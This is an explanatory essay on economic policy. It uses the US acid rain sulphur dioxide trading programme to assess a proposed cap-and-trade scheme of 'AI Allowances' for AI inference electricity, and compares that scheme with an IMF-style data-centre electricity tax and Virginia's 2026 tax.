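Sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, although coal plants generated 25% more electricity. In 2005 they were about 41% below their 1980 level, according to EPA's *Acid Rain Program, 2005 Progress Report* (2007). Emissions stayed above 8.95 million tons until 2007 because companies were using allowances they had saved. By 2010 they were down to 5.1 million.

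Schmalensee and Stavins estimate that the programme cost $0.5 to 2 billion a year. Studies found that it saved between 15 and 90% compared with more rigid rules, depending mostly on which hypothetical rule the researchers used for comparison. No serious pollution hot spots appeared, though some people had feared that trading would concentrate pollution in a few places.

The benefits came to between $59 billion and $116 billion a year, which easily justified the cap, but more than 95% of them had little to do with acid rain. Lakes and forests recovered more slowly than expected. Most of the benefits came from reducing the fine particles that sulphur dioxide also forms. Researchers found that these were much more harmful than anyone had known, but only in the decade after 1990, when Congress had already set the cap.

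Cheaper rail transport accounts for some of the fall in sulphur dioxide emissions. The cheapest low-sulphur coal comes from Wyoming and Montana, far from most coal plants. After Congress freed railways to set their own rates, the cost of carrying this coal to the Midwest fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Emissions at the plants in the programme were already falling before it began. Schmalensee and Stavins cite an estimate that about a third of the early reductions were due to cheaper rail transport and two-thirds to the programme. Even if a third of the benefits would have come without the programme, two-thirds of the lowest benefit estimate is still about 20 times the highest cost.

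Cheap coal also lowered the cost of compliance, and would have done so under a more rigid law, so trading was not the only reason the cost was low. But a law requiring a scrubber at every plant might have prevented companies from switching to low-sulphur coal instead, which cost many of them less. In the first phase, 52% of units complied mainly by changing or blending their coal, and only about 10% installed scrubbers.

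### What the AI proposal would regulate

Marco Bornstein, an independent researcher, and Amrit Singh Bedi of the University of Central Florida think AI companies rely too much on ever larger models and more chips, which raises emissions and shuts out universities and small firms. Their example of a better approach is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built competitive models at low cost while American export rules limited its access to chips. They infer that milder pressure could make other companies more efficient.

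The proposal covers companies that perform more than a certain number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single calculations such as a multiplication, but it doesn't specify the number. It limits only inference for customers, not training, because Bornstein and Bedi fear that limiting training would damage research. Companies would receive free "AI Allowances" each year, which they could use, sell or save. Those that exceeded their allowances would face heavy penalties.

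An AI Allowance is an amount of power, such as one megawatt. Megawatt-hours would suit an annual limit better, so the examples below use that unit.

The paper describes two ways in which existing carbon markets give out free allowances. With "grandfathering", a company's allocation depends on its past emissions:

**allowances = past emissions × shrinking factor**

A factor of 0.9, for instance, gives a company 90% of what it used to emit. With "benchmarking", the allocation depends on what the company produces:

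**allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor**

For a steelmaker, output is tonnes of steel and the benchmark is the carbon dioxide that an efficient producer emits per tonne. Existing schemes set the benchmark at 90% of the industry average or at the level of the most efficient 10% of producers. The assistance factor is normally 1, but a regulator could raise it for companies that run on clean power or might move abroad, and lower it for those that burn fossil fuels or broke the rules the year before.

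Bornstein and Bedi choose benchmarking to allocate allowances among AI companies. They would measure a company's output by the number of operations it performs and set the benchmark as the electricity needed per operation. They reject giving every company the same number of allowances because OpenAI, with hundreds of millions of users, would have to turn customers away.

### An example with two AI companies

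Suppose companies A and B each performed 100 trillion trillion operations last year, roughly a tenth of the paper's estimate for OpenAI. On average they used 400 megawatt-hours per trillion trillion operations. The regulator sets the benchmark at 90% of that, or 360 megawatt-hours, with an assistance factor of 1. The table also shows the allowances they would receive under grandfathering with a factor of 0.9.

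| | Company A | Company B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MWh per trillion trillion operations | 300 | 500 | |
| Electricity used (MWh) | 30,000 | 50,000 | 80,000 |
| Allowances by grandfathering | 27,000 | 45,000 | 72,000 |
| Allowances by benchmarking | 36,000 | 36,000 | 72,000 |
| Grandfathering, after both double their operations | 27,000 | 45,000 | 72,000 |
| Benchmarking, after both double their operations | 72,000 | 72,000 | 144,000 |

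Under benchmarking, A has 6,000 allowances to spare in the first year, which it can sell to B at $30 each for $180,000. B is still 8,000 short, so it has to cut its electricity use per trillion trillion operations from 500 megawatt-hours to 420, or do 16% less computing.

Benchmarking treats efficient companies better than grandfathering does, because grandfathering gives B two-thirds more allowances than A for the same amount of computing only because B wasted more electricity in the past. But benchmarking doesn't fix the total number of allowances, as grandfathering does. When both companies double their operations, it gives them enough allowances to use 80% more electricity than they did at the start.

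### Is it a cap?

The proposal is therefore an efficiency standard with trading, much like CAFE with its credits. Bornstein and Bedi distinguish cap-and-trade from "credit programs", in which companies earn credits for beating a baseline and total emissions can rise as an industry grows. Their scheme is closer to a credit program, though they call it cap-and-trade.

A benchmark that falls each year as companies become more efficient would not necessarily reduce the total number of operations, although they argue that it would. A lower benchmark reduces the electricity allowed per operation, so total allowances fall only if the benchmark falls faster than computing grows. If the benchmark fell tenfold while operations rose fifteenfold, roughly what the IEA's figures imply for AI tasks in 2025, the regulator would give out 50% more allowances.

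A simple remedy, found in the acid rain law, is to fix the total in advance and cut every company's allocation by the same percentage to fit it. With a cap of 72,000, companies A and B would each get 36,000 allowances even after doubling their operations. Each company would still have a reason to compute more, to take a larger share from its rivals, so basing allocations on a past year or auctioning the allowances would be better. The regulator would also have to choose the cap, and the paper gives no method for choosing it.

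A fixed cap on total electricity use is hard to combine with growth in AI. The paper considers the objection that regulation would slow innovation or make a country lose its lead in AI, and aims for a scheme that would do neither. Letting allowances grow with output largely meets the objection, but only because it lets electricity use grow too.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would do less computing under their system than without it. The argument has four steps:

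1. A company performs *x* operations a year. More operations give better results, so the model's error is *x*^(−*k*), where *k* is a positive number.
2. Each operation costs *a*, for electricity, cooling and equipment. The company chooses *x* to make error plus cost as small as possible.
3. It stops when the next operation would reduce the error by no more than it costs. This gives *x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)).
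4. With trading, each operation also uses up an allowance that the company could have sold for *b*. The cost rises to *a* + *b*, so *x* = (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1)), which is smaller.

If *k* is 1 and both *a* and *b* are 0.01, the company goes from 10 operations to 7.07, a fall of 29%.

The algebra is correct, but the number of allowances does not appear in the result. The proof assumes that they have a price. Suppose every company is the same and the regulator gives each one enough allowances for 10 operations. At a price of 0.01, they would all want to perform 7.07 operations and sell their remaining allowances, but nobody would buy. The price would fall to zero and every company would go back to 10 operations. Computing falls only if the regulator issues fewer allowances than companies would otherwise use.

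The proof also treats a company's allocation as fixed, whereas under benchmarking it grows with the company's own computing. Company A earns 1.2 allowances for each one it uses, because the benchmark is 360 and it needs only 300. Each operation then costs it 0.01 + 0.01 × (1 − 1.2), or 0.008, less than without the scheme, so it would perform 11.2 operations instead of 10. Company B earns only 0.72 allowances for each one it uses, so it would cut back to 8.8. The paper's suggestion of basing allocations on a two-year average of output would delay this effect but not remove it.

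In this example, a company that needed half the benchmark electricity would pay nothing for an extra operation, because the spare allowance would cover the whole cost. A more efficient company could make money by running calculations that nobody wanted.

The model leaves out efficiency as well. A company in the proof can respond to a higher cost only by doing fewer operations and accepting worse results, and in the example the error rises from 0.10 to 0.14. The model also has no customers, so in it a company that uses more computing on each answer looks the same as one that serves more people.

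### Counting operations

A sulphur dioxide monitor measures the harmful pollutant itself. The AI scheme would need to measure both electricity and operations. Electricity is easy to meter, although a regulator would have to separate the electricity used for inference from the building's other consumption. Operations are harder to measure, and the paper does not propose a way to check them. Companies would report their own counts, and higher counts would bring more allowances. Operations also vary in the energy they need, since a chip can multiply 4-bit numbers with much less energy than 16-bit ones.

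Counting operations also weakens the incentive to use fewer of them. DeepSeek saved computing largely by using only part of its model for each token, the method the paper praises most, which reduces the number of operations per answer. If company A did the same and halved its operations, it would use 15,000 megawatt-hours and receive 18,000 allowances. Its surplus would fall from 6,000 to 3,000, though the lower electricity bill would still make the change worthwhile.

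A regulator could count solved tasks instead, but it would then have to check the quality of answers and treat very different tasks alike. A steel benchmark avoids this problem because one tonne of a given grade is much like another.

The exemption for training leaves a large gap, since research and development probably took most of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024. The boundary between training and inference is also hard to enforce, because companies run finished models to produce text for training new ones and could describe much of their inference as research.

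The scheme may not help small companies much. Only organisations above the size threshold receive allowances, so a university or start-up below it would have nothing to sell. Among the regulated companies, the largest often have the newest chips and the most efficient buildings, so smaller rivals might end up buying allowances from them.

### Computing that moves abroad

A power station has to be connected to its customers, but a chatbot can answer from another continent with little delay. Bornstein and Bedi use the term "AI leakage" for computing that moves to countries with laxer rules, and they propose free allowances to prevent it. Free allowances reduce the average cost of staying, but they help inefficient companies less, since those companies still have to buy more allowances and so have the most to gain by leaving. Singapore's restrictions probably sent some data centres to Johor,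 even though companies in Singapore did not have to buy allowances.

A government could instead require allowances for every AI request from its residents, wherever the servers are. Companies would then gain no advantage by moving servers abroad, but officials would need to verify electricity use in foreign data centres.

### Taxing data-centre electricity

A tax does not require counting operations. The theorem supports it equally well, since a tax of *b* per operation gives exactly the same result as an allowance price of *b*. The main difference is that the money goes to the government instead of to the most efficient companies.

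The IMF's *Carbon Emissions from AI and Crypto Are Surging* (2024), by the economists Shafik Hebous and Nate Vernon-Lin, puts the right tax on data centres at $0.032 per kilowatt-hour, or $0.052 if it also covers the harm from air pollution. The method comes from their earlier paper on cryptocurrency, *Cryptocarbon* (2023). It converts the carbon price needed to limit global warming to 2°C into a charge per kilowatt-hour, using the average emissions from the electricity. The charge is lower for data centres than for cryptocurrency because data centres tend to be in places with cleaner power.

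Using an average makes the tax simple but inaccurate. The table shows what a 100-megawatt site running constantly would pay in a year at the lower rate and at the IMF's 2030 carbon price of $85 a tonne.

| Source of power | Electricity tax | Carbon price |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | $28 million | $74 million |
| Gas | $28 million | $30 million |
| New wind or nuclear | $28 million | $0 |

Hebous and Vernon acknowledge that the tax gives an operator no reason to choose cleaner power. They would prefer a carbon price on the whole economy and suggest the tax only where governments have not adopted one. Bornstein and Bedi make the same criticism and add that a tax would drive companies abroad. But their own benchmark also does not account for the source of power unless the regulator adjusts the assistance factor, and a government could adjust a tax just as easily. The IMF suggests giving credits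 to operators that sign contracts for zero-emission power.

The effect on demand would probably be modest. If electricity costs $0.10 per kilowatt-hour and makes up a tenth of the cost of AI, the higher rate would raise that cost by about 5%. Even if people used 2% less AI for each 1% rise in price, use would fall by about 10%, less than the 17% growth in data centres' electricity consumption in 2025.

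Virginia introduced a tax like this in July 2026. *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as the first statewide American tax tied to data-centre electricity use. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) sets the rate at $0.011 per kilowatt-hour until June 2028, about a third of the IMF's lower figure. The same rate applies to all power, including power generated on site, so an operator cannot avoid the tax by installing its own gas turbines.

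The state keeps at most $600 million a year and refunds the rest to operators in proportion to what they paid. Revenue reaches that amount when data centres use about 55 TWh. If they used 70 TWh, the refund would lower the effective rate to about $0.0086 per kWh. The tax therefore weakens as consumption grows beyond that point, which is the opposite of what a government trying to limit consumption would want.

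Virginia taxed data centres' electricity use mainly to raise revenue. The technology industry had long defended its tax breaks in the state by threatening to build elsewhere, according to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*. Democrats in the state senate bet that the threat had weakened because other states were also considering restrictions. The tax raised about $26 million in its first two months instead of the expected $100 million, according to Scott (2026), *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly*. It is unclear whether companies paid late or used less taxable electricity than the state had forecast.

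Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, worries that the income could give Virginia a financial interest in having more data centres. That risk is real while revenue is below $600 million, but above that level the state gains nothing more from this tax when consumption grows.

### Where a carbon market already exists

The European Union, California and South Korea already limit emissions from power stations through carbon markets, so a separate limit on AI there may not reduce emissions at all. Suppose a carbon market allows 100 million tonnes of emissions a year, and an AI scheme saves 5 TWh of gas-fired electricity. Power stations emit 2 million tonnes less and need 2 million fewer allowances. The price of allowances falls, and steelworks or other power stations buy the spare ones and emit the 2 million tonnes instead. An electricity tax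 on data centres has the same weakness.

The result is worse if the scheme pushes computing out of Europe. Moving 1 TWh of computing to peninsular Malaysia raises emissions there by about 750,000 tonnes, while European emissions stay at the cap.

This argument assumes that the cap is fixed and binding. China's national market has so far given power stations allowances in proportion to the electricity they generate, so less demand from AI would also mean fewer allowances. Many American states have no carbon market. And if companies already hold more allowances than they need, they may never use the ones an AI scheme frees.

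An emissions market can collapse when overlapping rules are much stricter than its cap, as the sulphur dioxide market did. Once the harm from fine particles was clear, the government wanted deeper cuts, but the 1990 law gave the EPA no power to lower the cap. In 2005 the agency tried to lower it indirectly by making power stations in many states give up extra allowances for each ton they emitted. Allowance prices rose above $1,200 a ton that year. In July 2008 a court struck the rule down because it let plants trade across state lines regardless of which states' air they polluted, and the price fell from $315 to $115 in a day. The EPA replaced the rule with limits for each state, and by 2012 an allowance sold for 56 cents.

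Sulphur dioxide emissions kept falling even though allowances were almost worthless, because the newer rules required more than the cap did. An AI scheme could not push emissions below a carbon market's cap in this way, because data centres account for only a small part of the emissions the market covers. For the electricity savings to lower total emissions, a government would have to cancel the carbon allowances that the AI scheme freed. It could also cancel the same number without an AI scheme and let companies find the cheapest way to cut emissions.
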